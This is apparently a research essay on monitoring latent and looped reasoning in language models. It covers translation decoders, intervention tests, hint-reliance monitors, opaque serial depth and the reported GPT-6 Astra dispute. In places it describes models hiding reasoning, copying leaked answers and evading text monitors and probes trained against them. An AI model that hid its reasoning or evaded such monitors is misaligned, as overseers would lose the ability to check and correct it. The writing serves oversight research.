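The logit lens works fairly well on small arithmetic models when they answer correctly. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* searched the words nearest to Coconut's and CODI's latent thoughts for the calculations in known solutions. When the search could also use numbers from the question, it found a complete solution for 71 to 93 percent of correct answers but only 24 to 36 percent of wrong ones. Some drop is expected, because a model that answers wrongly may not have followed any valid solution. But overseers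 most need an explanation when the answer is wrong. The search also requires known solutions, and the paper had up to ten for each problem.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, build the translation into training. They pair each latent thought with one step of a written solution, such as "12 × 3 = 36", and train a decoder to write that step from the thought:

step loss = − sum over k and j of log p(token j of step k | thought k, earlier tokens of step k)

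This decoder, like the one for learned codes, doesn't receive the question. Gradients flow back through the decoder into the thoughts, which pushes each thought to hold the information its step requires. After training, the model answers without the decoder, so the method adds no computation at that stage. A researcher can reattach the decoder to display the thoughts.

Wei and colleagues developed this design mainly to fix a training failure. When they extended Coconut to five latent thoughts, its accuracy could collapse to 12.5 percent. In the collapsed models, the thoughts were nearly identical and held mostly numbers, with almost no information about whether to add, subtract or multiply. Adding the step loss raised the GPT-2 version of Coconut from 36.6 to 44.8 percent on GSM8K, above the 42.7 percent of a model that wrote out its steps. Developers therefore have reason to adopt the design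 for its accuracy, and it also gives them a way to read the thoughts.

The pairing could even make human labels usable again. Annotators could judge the written steps, and a developer could attach each judgment to the matching thought. That would work only if the thought contains the step the decoder prints, including when the model makes a mistake. The decoder is trained on reference solutions, so its training includes few examples of bad steps.

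The decoder can also fail outright on other subjects. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026) trained a SIM-CoT model on everyday-knowledge questions, and the decoder printed a phrase beginning with "People" for every thought, whatever the question.

### Reasons reconstructed after the verdict

Scorers can also do their own reasoning in vectors. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatentGRM, a reward model that compares two written responses against a list of criteria and outputs only its choice. It learned from written evaluations that an encoder compressed into latent thoughts, with about eight tokens per thought. Each thought is a weighted mixture of ten word embeddings, much like a soft token. With five votes per comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 69.0 percent accuracy over eight test sets, against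 68.1 percent for a judge that wrote out its evaluations, and took about a ninth as many steps.

Yuan and colleagues trained an interpreter to show the reasons behind a verdict. It receives the original task and the saved thoughts, and writes a full evaluation after the judge has finished, so it has no effect on the verdict. They compared it with a network that received only the task, and with one that also received the judge's hidden states from processing the thoughts.

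| What the network receives | Verdicts on single criteria (F1) | Evaluations with every verdict right (%) | Word overlap with the original (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 40.2 | 18.6 | 63.4 |
| Task and hidden states | 69.4 | 33.0 | 68.2 |
| Task and saved thoughts | 98.9 | 94.0 | 79.2 |

In the first row, a network with no access to the thoughts wrote evaluations that shared much of their wording with the originals but often got the individual verdicts wrong. Because the text is fluent, someone who had only the reconstruction might find it convincing.

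The last row is weaker evidence that the interpreter works than it looks. The encoder produced the thoughts in this test by compressing a written evaluation, and the interpreter recovered that text. When LatentGRM judges a new pair of responses, it generates its own thoughts, so there is no original text to compare the reconstruction with.

Yuan and colleagues tried the interpreter on self-generated thoughts by giving its text to another model as feedback for revising an answer. The revised answers met 80.5 percent of the criteria the originals had failed, compared with 78.7 percent for feedback from the judge that writes. The feedback was useful, but the interpreter also sees the responses and the criteria, so it may have worked out some of the criticism itself rather than reading it from the thoughts.

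The reconstruction's mistakes can be hard to spot. In one case, a response gave the correct formula for arranging the letters of "MADAM" but calculated 60 instead of 30. In the original evaluation, the response failed the criterion of applying the formula correctly. The reconstruction marked that criterion as met, though it noted the wrong calculation a few lines later. Its other 15 verdicts were correct, so the text as a whole would not have made a reader suspicious.

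### Changing a thought to test its translation

A translation can be unfaithful in two ways. The translator may add a plausible reason that isn't in the vector, or it may correctly report information that the model never used. If an original text exists, comparing the translation with it can expose an invented reason. To find out what the model used, researchers have to change the vector, hold everything else fixed and see whether the answer changes as it should if the translation is right.

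Yuan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on LatentGRM with 398 pairs of responses. They edited one criterion to favor a particular response, let the judge generate thoughts under the edited criteria, and then replayed those thoughts alongside the original criteria. The judge's preference moved towards that response by an average of 2.75 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 16. Thoughts generated after only rewording the criterion had a much smaller effect. The judge's thoughts therefore carry information that affects its verdict. The test doesn't show that the interpreter describes this information correctly. To show that, researchers would have to edit a thought until one reconstructed verdict changed, then check that the preference changed to match.

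Readable content can also appear in models that lack the mechanism it seems to reveal. In June 2026, Aswal and colleagues reported this for both arithmetic and Coconut's apparent search. They used the same control for both, a model that receives learned filler tokens instead of its own hidden states. The logit lens found numbers from the reference solutions more often in the control than in CODI, even though the control solved only 26.4 percent of GSM8K and CODI solved 41.8 percent. In all the models, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the written steps less closely as the reasoning went on. Finding the right numbers in a thought therefore doesn't show that the model used them to calculate its answer.

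They then tested what the thoughts did. They ran each model on one problem, ran it again on a problem with a different answer, and pasted the first run's thoughts into the second. The effect is

effect = 1 − KL(after pasting) / KL(before pasting)

where KL measures how far the second run's word probabilities are from the first run's. A value of 1 means that the pasted thoughts fully restored the first answer, and 0 means they had no effect. On logic puzzles, the thoughts had almost no effect. On arithmetic, pasting all of them together restored more of Coconut's and CODI's original behavior than pasting any other part of the run.

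Removing a model's thoughts can give a different impression of their influence than pasting them in. CODI's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 41.8 to 25.6 percent without its thoughts. But a version of Coconut with a partly shuffled training schedule improved from 30.8 to 39.1 percent, although pasting in its thoughts strongly affected its answers. Evidently thoughts that a model doesn't need can still influence its answers when they are present, so an overseer couldn't conclude that a thought was harmless because it was unnecessary.

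These interventions have limits too. Pasting in or altering a thought can put the network in a state it would never reach by itself, and more than one mechanism can explain the same result. Aswal and colleagues also worked mostly with GPT-2, a small model.

### A chess model that hardly uses its thoughts

The result that gives the most reason for skepticism comes from a larger model and a different subject, chess. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 12,002 chess positions with written explanations in five parts. Kshirsagar then replaced the first two parts with four latent thoughts and used reinforcement learning to reward legal moves according to their quality. In July 2026, Kshirsagar reported the effect of replacing the latent thoughts with other content, before and after the reinforcement learning.

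| Content of the four thought positions | Legal moves before (%) | Legal moves after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One average vector for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of the same magnitude | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

Replacing the thoughts with the same vector for every board did not hurt the model's performance. A second test of the final model on 1,000 boards gave the same result, although removing the thought positions altogether reduced performance slightly in that test. Reinforcement learning made the model play more legal moves but did not make it depend on the content of its thoughts.

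Kshirsagar also tried to read the latent thoughts with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that corrects for the layers between the vector and the output. On the model's written chess reasoning, the lens identified the piece the model was about to name roughly 94 percent of the time. On the latent thoughts it returned mostly noise, and its success on text makes this negative result more credible. The thoughts for different boards were also nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. A latent reward model would have very little to score in such thoughts, because good and bad plans would look almost the same.

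This result may not generalize. The model still wrote three of its five sections in words, so it could reason there. It also matched the chess engine's best move only 9 or 10 percent of the time at every stage, so there may have been little reasoning for the thoughts to carry. All the results come from a single training run. Although the totals were equal, random vectors changed the model's move on 18 of 100 boards before reinforcement learning. Some of the differences may be numerical variation, since the final model scored 61 percent in one evaluation and 58 percent in another.

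The result conflicts with tests of Switch, a latent reasoner that solves mathematics problems. On problems it had solved using its latent steps, replacing the latent vectors with zeros cut accuracy from 100 to 33.3 percent. Skipping the steps cut it by 19 points, and using random vectors cut it by 9.5. The Switch paper concludes that the steps contribute to the answers, while Kshirsagar interprets nearly the same ordering as a sign that the content of latent steps doesn't matter.

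The zeros can't settle this, because a model never sees a zero vector in training and may fail for that reason alone. The random vectors are more informative, and they lowered scores in mathematics but not in chess. But the Switch test used only problems the model had already solved, so a disturbance could lower the score but not raise it. In the chess test, gains on some boards could cancel losses on others. A fair comparison would count both gains and losses on all the problems.

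The arithmetic results from Aswal and colleagues suggest that both accounts can be true of different models. Latent thoughts matter when a model needs them to solve the task, but training on another task can leave them nearly empty. Each new latent model would therefore need its own tests before anyone could trust a readout of its thoughts.

### Catching a model that relies on a hint

An overseer may not need a full translation if a monitor can detect the behavior in question. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* tests this directly, which makes it more relevant to oversight than the many studies of accuracy. Models answered the same question with and without a hint, a sentence that always suggested the correct answer. A run counted as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the suggested one. A monitor then had to identify these cases from the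 hinted run alone.

The experimenters used versions of Llama-3.2-1B that answered directly, wrote out their steps, or reasoned in latent thoughts with CODI or SIM-CoT. The latent models didn't follow hints at first. Telling CODI the correct answer lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 55.5 to 30.7 percent. So the experimenters trained every version to follow hints, until each was right more than 90 percent of the time when given a hint.

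The table gives each monitor's ROC-AUC for distinguishing runs that relied on the hint from runs that didn't. Each value is the monitor's score on new test sets plus the reported drop in score on those sets, so rounding may put it off by about 0.01.

| Task and model | Monitor reads the model's text | Monitor reads logit-lens translations | Probe on answer activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, direct answer | 0.87 | – | 0.91 |
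| Arithmetic, written steps | 0.92 | – | 0.91 |
| Arithmetic, CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic, SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Everyday knowledge, direct answer | 0.71 | – | 0.94 |
| Everyday knowledge, written steps | 0.68 | – | 0.81 |
| Everyday knowledge, CODI | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Everyday knowledge, SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In arithmetic, the monitor did better with written steps than with latent thoughts, but translating the latent thoughts removed most of that difference. On everyday knowledge, written reasoning gave the monitor no advantage. The experimenters conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the network's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent.

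The paper attributes the difference between tasks to whether a hint leaves a contradiction. Arithmetic that leads to 1,200 can't support an answer of 1,020. When the model relied on a hint in arithmetic, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent when it didn't. On everyday-knowledge questions, the model can write a plausible case for almost any option, and its reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in only 26 percent of the runs that relied on a hint and 7 percent of the others. Swapping in reasoning from other questions to create contradictions raised the text monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82.

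SIM-CoT's own decoder did not help. In arithmetic, a monitor using it scored about 0.83, well below the score with the logit lens, even though training had tied every thought to a written step. Supervision that makes thoughts more accurate doesn't necessarily make them easier to monitor.

The high scores may be weaker evidence than they appear that monitors can read a model's thoughts. Because the hint was always correct, a model relied on it only when it would otherwise have got the question wrong. A monitor could therefore do well by recognizing hard questions, which would explain how one that saw no reasoning scored 0.87 in arithmetic. Latent reward models have the same problem, since they too could score well without reading the reasoning.

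The type of reasoning also mattered more when the monitors were tested on new questions. Scores held up in arithmetic, but on a second set of everyday questions the probe's score fell to 0.53 for SIM-CoT (close to guessing), 0.74 for CODI, 0.76 for written steps and 0.88 for direct answers. An overseer can't train a new probe for every subject, so these results weaken the claim that latent reasoning is no harder to monitor.

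These findings are compatible with the warning from Aswal and colleagues. A monitor can work with any signal that accompanies the behavior, while an explanation has to identify the cause. But a signal that isn't part of the cause can disappear when the model changes. For example, training a model to score well with the monitor could remove the signal and leave the behavior. Researchers have already produced this kind of evasion against text monitors and probes.

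### Rerunning the reasoning from one step

Resampling can measure the effect of a step without access to the network's internals. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) apply it to sentences in written reasoning. They stop a chain of thought at a sentence, have the model continue about 100 times, and compare the final answers from continuations that keep the sentence with those where the model wrote something with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step tended to have the largest effects.

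If "3 × 12 = 36" leads to 28 in 95 of 100 continuations, and other sentences at that point lead to 28 in 60 of 100, the sentence raised the chance of that answer by 35 percentage points. This is evidence that the sentence affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the step is acceptable. In the version of Maya's problem with the leaked note, replacing the copied step with honest work could still lead to 28 nearly every time, so the copying would appear to have no effect. An overseer would have to count how often later steps refer to the note as well as how often the answer changes.

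Building a latent reward model already involves collecting much of the data for a similar test. If 40 percent of the completions succeed after the second thought and 90 percent after the third, the third thought made a large difference. With the 128 completions per thought that You and colleagues used, the sampling error of that 50-point gap is only about five points. Plain Coconut would need added noise to be tested this way.

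Resampling a latent thought would show only that the thought mattered. In text, researchers can sort the alternatives by meaning and see that a run changed because the model chose a different plan, but a noisy vector has no description to sort by. Learned codes would at least provide a definite list of alternatives to try. With vectors, resampling would be most useful for deciding which thoughts to translate. There would be little point in translating a thought if replacing it never changed anything, as in most of the chess tests.

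### Written reasoning can mislead too

People who would rather read a model's internals point out that written reasoning is often unfaithful too, and recent evidence supports them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Aswal and colleagues cite later studies in which "aha" moments and self-checks in a chain of thought had little effect on the answer.

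Before reinforcement learning, the chess model wrongly declared checkmate on 19 of 100 boards and gave reasons each time. Kshirsagar found that these explanations were nearly copies of one another. Their average text similarity across different boards was 0.68, compared with 0.27 for explanations of ordinary moves. The model seems to have filled in a template with the name of a piece and a square, without working out whether the king could escape.

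So an overseer can't take a written chain as a record of what the network computed. But even an unfaithful sentence gives a reader a specific claim to test. The false checkmates were easy to catch because a chess program could check the text's claim about the board. Someone has to translate a vector before a reader can learn anything from it, and the translation may be wrong about the vector even if the vector is a good guide to the model. Access to internals also helps with models that write out their steps. In the hint experiment on everyday questions, the probe scored 0.81 on the model with written steps and the text monitor scored 0.68, and a developer who keeps the text can use both the probe and the monitor.

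### Asking people to find the copied answers

An experiment on this question should test whether people can tell why a run scored well. Researchers could train a text version and a latent version of the same model on problems that come with a note containing the answer, which the model must not use. To find out which runs copied, they could rerun each one with the same random seed but a different answer in the note. A run that copied would usually change its answer to match. This check works equally well for both versions and doesn't require translating latent states into text.

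Researchers would train a scorer for each version, text and latent, with automatic labels and check whether it preferred the runs that copied. Then they would show people pairs of high-scoring runs, one honest and one copied, and ask which was which. Both runs in a pair would be on the same problem, so people couldn't use its difficulty as a clue. For the text version, people would read the chain of thought. For the latent version, half would read a decoder's translation of the actual thoughts, and the other half a translation of thoughts from an unrelated run. If both groups did equally well, the decoder would not be giving people any useful information from the actual thoughts.

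The researchers would also swap individual thoughts between honest and copied runs and check whether the answers changed as the translations predicted. They would then train both models further to get high scores and repeat the test with new readers. If people could still pick out the copied runs from translations about as often as from text, they could check what a latent score rewards. If they could do it only from text, a developer who selected runs by a latent score could not tell that the score had started to reward copying.

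## How much of frontier models' reasoning still passes through sampled tokens

The leading commercial models still write their reasoning one sampled token at a time, so an overseer has text to read. But a model can also do part of the work inside the network and write down only the result. If it copies an answer, for example, a reader of the chain of thought can catch this only if the copying appears in the text. A September 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about how large this hidden part has become.

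### What is known about Astra

Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of its development. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis, says the article compared OpenAI's approach with Huginn's. The reported design is therefore a looped transformer, not an older kind of recurrent network that carries its state from word to word.

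Others shared Greenblatt's alarm. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called OpenAI's use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

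Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details later. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes The Information's report but says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though not by design.

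OpenAI has confirmed that Astra writes less, but not that it loops its layers. The looping has only been reported, though OpenAI's statements are consistent with it. In September, outsiders did not know how many times Astra repeats its layers, whether that number varies with the problem, or whether any internal state carries over from one token to the next. They also couldn't calculate a depth from Pachocki's ratio, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design.

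### Why looping differs from feeding thoughts back

Unlike Coconut, a looped model still draws an ordinary token after its passes, so best-of-N and step scoring run on its text as before.

Raschka, who writes about language-model design, points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. It adds computation before each token, as extra layers in a larger model would. If the added computation lets a model write fewer intermediate steps, less of its reasoning is readable, but moving to a larger model could have the same effect.

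Hidden computation can also make the samples less useful. All 16 runs start from the same prompt, so their internal states are identical until the first token is sampled, unless something adds randomness, as Huginn's random start does. If the model has worked out Maya's 28 before sampling begins, best-of-16 chooses among 16 write-ups of the same conclusion. This can happen in a plain model too, but a model with more passes can work out more before the first token.

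### Measuring the hidden part

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in a Google DeepMind paper, introduced opaque serial depth to measure how much reasoning can bypass sampled tokens. Redwood Research describes the method as drawing the computation as a graph, with arrows from each operation to the operations that use its result. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't go through an "interpretable bottleneck", such as a written token. It counts only operations that must happen one after another, so making a network wider adds little to it.

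Suppose a network has 40 layers and takes 100 steps on a problem.

| Design | Serial work in the whole run (layers) | Longest stretch without readable text (layers) | Can a program draw different runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, 100 written tokens | 4,000 | 40 | Yes |
| Looped model, two passes for each of 100 written tokens | 8,000 | 80 | Yes |
| Vector feedback, 100 latent thoughts | 4,000 | 4,000 | Only with added randomness |
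| 100 written tokens, with a hidden state also carried forward | 4,000 | 4,000 | Yes |

The plain model and the vector-feedback model do the same amount of serial work, but the plain model writes a token after every 40 layers. Over 200 steps, its opaque depth would therefore stay at 40, while the vector-feedback model's would rise to 8,000.

The last row is a simplified version of *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026), a design published nine days after Astra's release. The model samples text, but part of its network also passes its final hidden state from each token to the next. After t tokens, the hidden path has gone through t times as many layers as that part contains. Zhang says it is not yet established whether the design improves reasoning. A developer could run best-of-N on such a model without changing anything, even though its tokens would no longer interrupt the hidden computation.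 We can therefore infer little about a model's opaque depth from whether it samples tokens.

Redwood's version of the measure, called NLS depth, adds rules about which outputs count as readable. The model must have learned to produce that kind of output at that point from material people can understand, such as ordinary text or code. Virtually all possible tokens must get their meaning from that training, and developers must not directly turn them into a code for something else. Training must not send gradients back through the token. These rules exclude both the merged tokens of *Multiplex Thinking* and learned codes, even though a program can sample them.

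Redwood counts depth in small operations that each combine two 32-bit values into one. For a standard transformer, this comes to roughly

NLS depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where d is the size of the hidden state, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because adding up d numbers in pairs takes about log₂ d rounds. With 40 layers, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer counts for 48 + 17 + 17 = 82, and the whole network for 3,280. Running all the layers twice gives 6,560. Feeding back six latent thoughts gives 19,680, which is more than any open-source model that reasons in text. Redwood puts the highest of those at no more than 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

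By this measure, a model within a factor of two of GPT-4 would still be much closer to ordinary models than to one that reasons at length in vectors. But a factor of two isn't negligible, since Redwood estimates that doubling depth through looping would match years of ordinary scaling. Looping doesn't have to increase depth, though. A developer could replace 120 separate layers with two passes through 60.

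A looped network may be able to do more than a plain network of equal depth. To name the capital of the country where someone was born, a network has to find the country and then look up its capital. In a plain network, the layers that store the capital may come before the network has found the country. A looped network runs those layers again on its next pass, when it can use the country it has found. If such cases are common, the depth figure could understate how much looping increases hidden reasoning.

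NLS depth measures what a design allows, whether or not the model uses it. It also counts text as readable even if reinforcement learning has garbled it, and it can miss agents that send each other vectors instead of words. Redwood itself attributes the high figure for the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in the definition, which counts long chains of operations that do very little computing.

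### What models can solve without writing

Researchers can test hidden reasoning more directly by having a model answer immediately. They usually express the difficulty of a problem as the time a person would need. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to the success rate and finds the length of problem that a model solves half the time. One way to write the curve is

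P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, T is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. With T at 3 minutes and b at 1, the model would solve 75 percent of one-minute problems and 25 percent of nine-minute ones.

GPT-5.5, the best model in that study, had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 373 days, with a 95 percent interval from 167 to 691 days. The study also measured problems by how many tokens o3-mini, an older reasoning model, writes to solve them, and on that scale GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens. This means GPT-5.5 could solve, without writing anything, about half of the problems for which o3-mini wrote roughly two pages of text that an overseer could have checked.

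Astra is well above that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite. If horizons had kept doubling every 373 days, going from 3 minutes to 15 would have taken about 2.4 years and reaching 40 about 3.8, but Astra and GPT-5.5 came out in the same year. The improvement was clearest on tasks that need several dependent steps, such as puzzles and chains of lookups.

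The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar jump. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on the institute's pre-deployment tests of frontier models, including a set of mathematics problems that the models had to solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve would take about 6 minutes. An earlier AISI estimate for Astra, also on mathematics, was 30 minutes.

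These tests measure accuracy, so they are indirect evidence about oversight. They show how much working a model can leave out when it has to, which may be more than it leaves out in ordinary use. A network might recognize a type of problem at once or try several approaches in parallel, so a problem that takes a person 40 minutes needn't involve a correspondingly long chain of hidden steps. A model that can do competition mathematics without writing out its working also may not be able to plan a long deception that way. Still, text-only monitoring can no longer rely on models having to write down their working on problems this hard.

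### Capability or architecture

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes two explanations for the decline in Astra's monitorability. One is that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes as it reasons, so it needs fewer tokens to recover from them. The other is that looping lets the model do more computation per token, so it needs to write fewer tokens.

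In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki writes that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't verbalize any reasoning. He adds that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that this reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. He reports that OpenAI's own evaluations show the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

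OpenAI examined the causes in November. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied what models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase that control. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

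perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token))

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki and colleagues call both their measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

The November finding about architecture and Pachocki's earlier denial that architecture was responsible can both be true if better pretraining would have caused a decline anyway and architectural changes can add to it. But the finding makes architecture harder to dismiss as a cause.

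The two causes are also hard to separate because looping can itself lower perplexity. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) reports that looped models predicted text better than similar models without loops, though the largest had only 3 billion parameters. Some of the apparent effect of better pretraining could therefore come from looping. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do better without written reasoning, but such models also tend to be newer and larger, so the cause can't be isolated from that correlation.

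### The same tools on less of the reasoning

Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, and a model has to split it into pieces and write down the result of each before starting the next. If each piece can be as hard as 6 minutes of human work, the model needs 80 pieces and writes 79 intermediate results. At 40 minutes per piece, it needs 12 and writes 11. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, and a model that solves half of all 40-minute problems couldn't rely on getting 12 in a row right. But the example shows why long tasks still produce text, and how much less they could produce if models can do harder pieces without writing anything down.

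A process reward model would run on both versions, but in the second it would have to score much larger jumps in reasoning. It might confirm that a result is right by redoing the work, but that wouldn't show how the original model reached it. In Maya's problem, a model that copied the answer from the leaked note and a model that calculated it could both write just "28".

The scores could favor runs that leave out more steps. If a program multiplies step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, a run with six steps that each score 0.97 gets 0.83, while a run that jumps to the answer in one step with the same score gets 0.97, so best-of-N would return the second run. The developer would not notice the problem from the results, because accuracy might stay the same or improve. Training can also favor leaving more out, as it did when RLTT rewarded every loop and the looped model's responses got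 shorter.

A developer could count the written steps in each run and send runs with few steps for closer review. That would help only if the model wrote out more of its reasoning in some runs than in others. If it no longer wrote out a particular part of the reasoning in any run, drawing more samples wouldn't reveal that part.

### Why developers want loops

A looped network reuses one block of layers, so it needs fewer parameters for the same depth (Zhang, 2026, *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*), which saves memory. Kahn reports that this kind of efficiency is valuable while businesses are complaining about the cost of the most advanced models.

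The repeated passes still take time and computation, but developers are finding ways to reduce both. Every loop works toward the same next token, so Zhang's method compares the final prediction with a weaker one from an earlier loop and uses the difference to choose a better token. With this method, models could run half as many loops and match or beat their usual accuracy with 22.5 to 48.2 percent less computation. That would help oversight a little, because fewer loops mean less hidden serial work.

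Bai's results strengthen the commercial case for looped models. At 700 million parameters, the looped model used its training text 1.7 times as efficiently as the standard model. One small version was about as fast as a model without loops, at 997 milliseconds against 1,001. Bai also converted an existing Qwen model into a looped one by training it further, which suggests that a company wouldn't have to train one from scratch.

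Writing fewer tokens also saves money. A hypothetical 40-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens runs 40,000 layers. If running its layers twice per token let it reach the same answer in 400 tokens, it would run 32,000. This would use a fifth less computation but leave the overseer with 60 percent less text. A company that decided on price and accuracy alone would choose the looped model.

### What companies could disclose

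Redwood Research's proposal for verified depth reports would address the main weakness of Pachocki's ratio. Companies would state a model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated by the same published method, so that anyone could work out what the figure means. The reports would cover the largest depth in regular use as well as typical depths, because a model with a variable number of loops could have a low average depth and a much higher maximum.

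Companies could also report how much a new architecture changes a model's overall ability and its ability without a chain of thought. Suppose that on past models, every 10-point gain on an overall index came with a 4-point gain on the same index without a chain of thought. If a new architecture raised the overall score by 10 points and the score without a chain of thought by 9, the extra 5 points would suggest that it had shifted reasoning out of the text. Companies could report this comparison without revealing how the architecture works.

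Redwood's outside reviews would take place about every six months, and perhaps whenever a new method greatly increases depth. Reviewers examining real misbehavior would look for the largest reasoning steps that never appeared in writing. Redwood also asks companies to show how much they invest in such architectures, for example as a share of research computing and staff. draganover wants all frontier developers to publish, as OpenAI has, how perplexity relates to what their models can do without written reasoning.

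Some of this information may reach regulators before the public. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-authored Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Under the EU's code of practice, developers submit such a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models.

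To settle the dispute over Astra's architecture, OpenAI would have to publish the depth of Astra and its predecessors, calculated the same way, and state whether any hidden state carries over between tokens. It would also need to compare a looped and a plain model trained on the same data to the same perplexity. Pachocki's emphasis on pretraining would look right if both models could solve equally hard problems without writing out their reasoning, but if the looped model could solve harder ones, architecture would be part of the cause.

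Neither result would show how much Astra relies on text in everyday use. To measure that, OpenAI could rerun a representative sample of real tasks with the written reasoning removed and have outside evaluators check how often Astra still succeeded. OpenAI would need to train Astra to do its best without writing, since it might otherwise fail for lack of practice. The tasks it still failed would be those for which it needs its sampled text. If it failed nearly all the long or dangerous tasks, overseers could still expect important reasoning to pass through text. If it succeeded on many of these tasks, best-of-N and process reward models would be checking text that Astra could do without.
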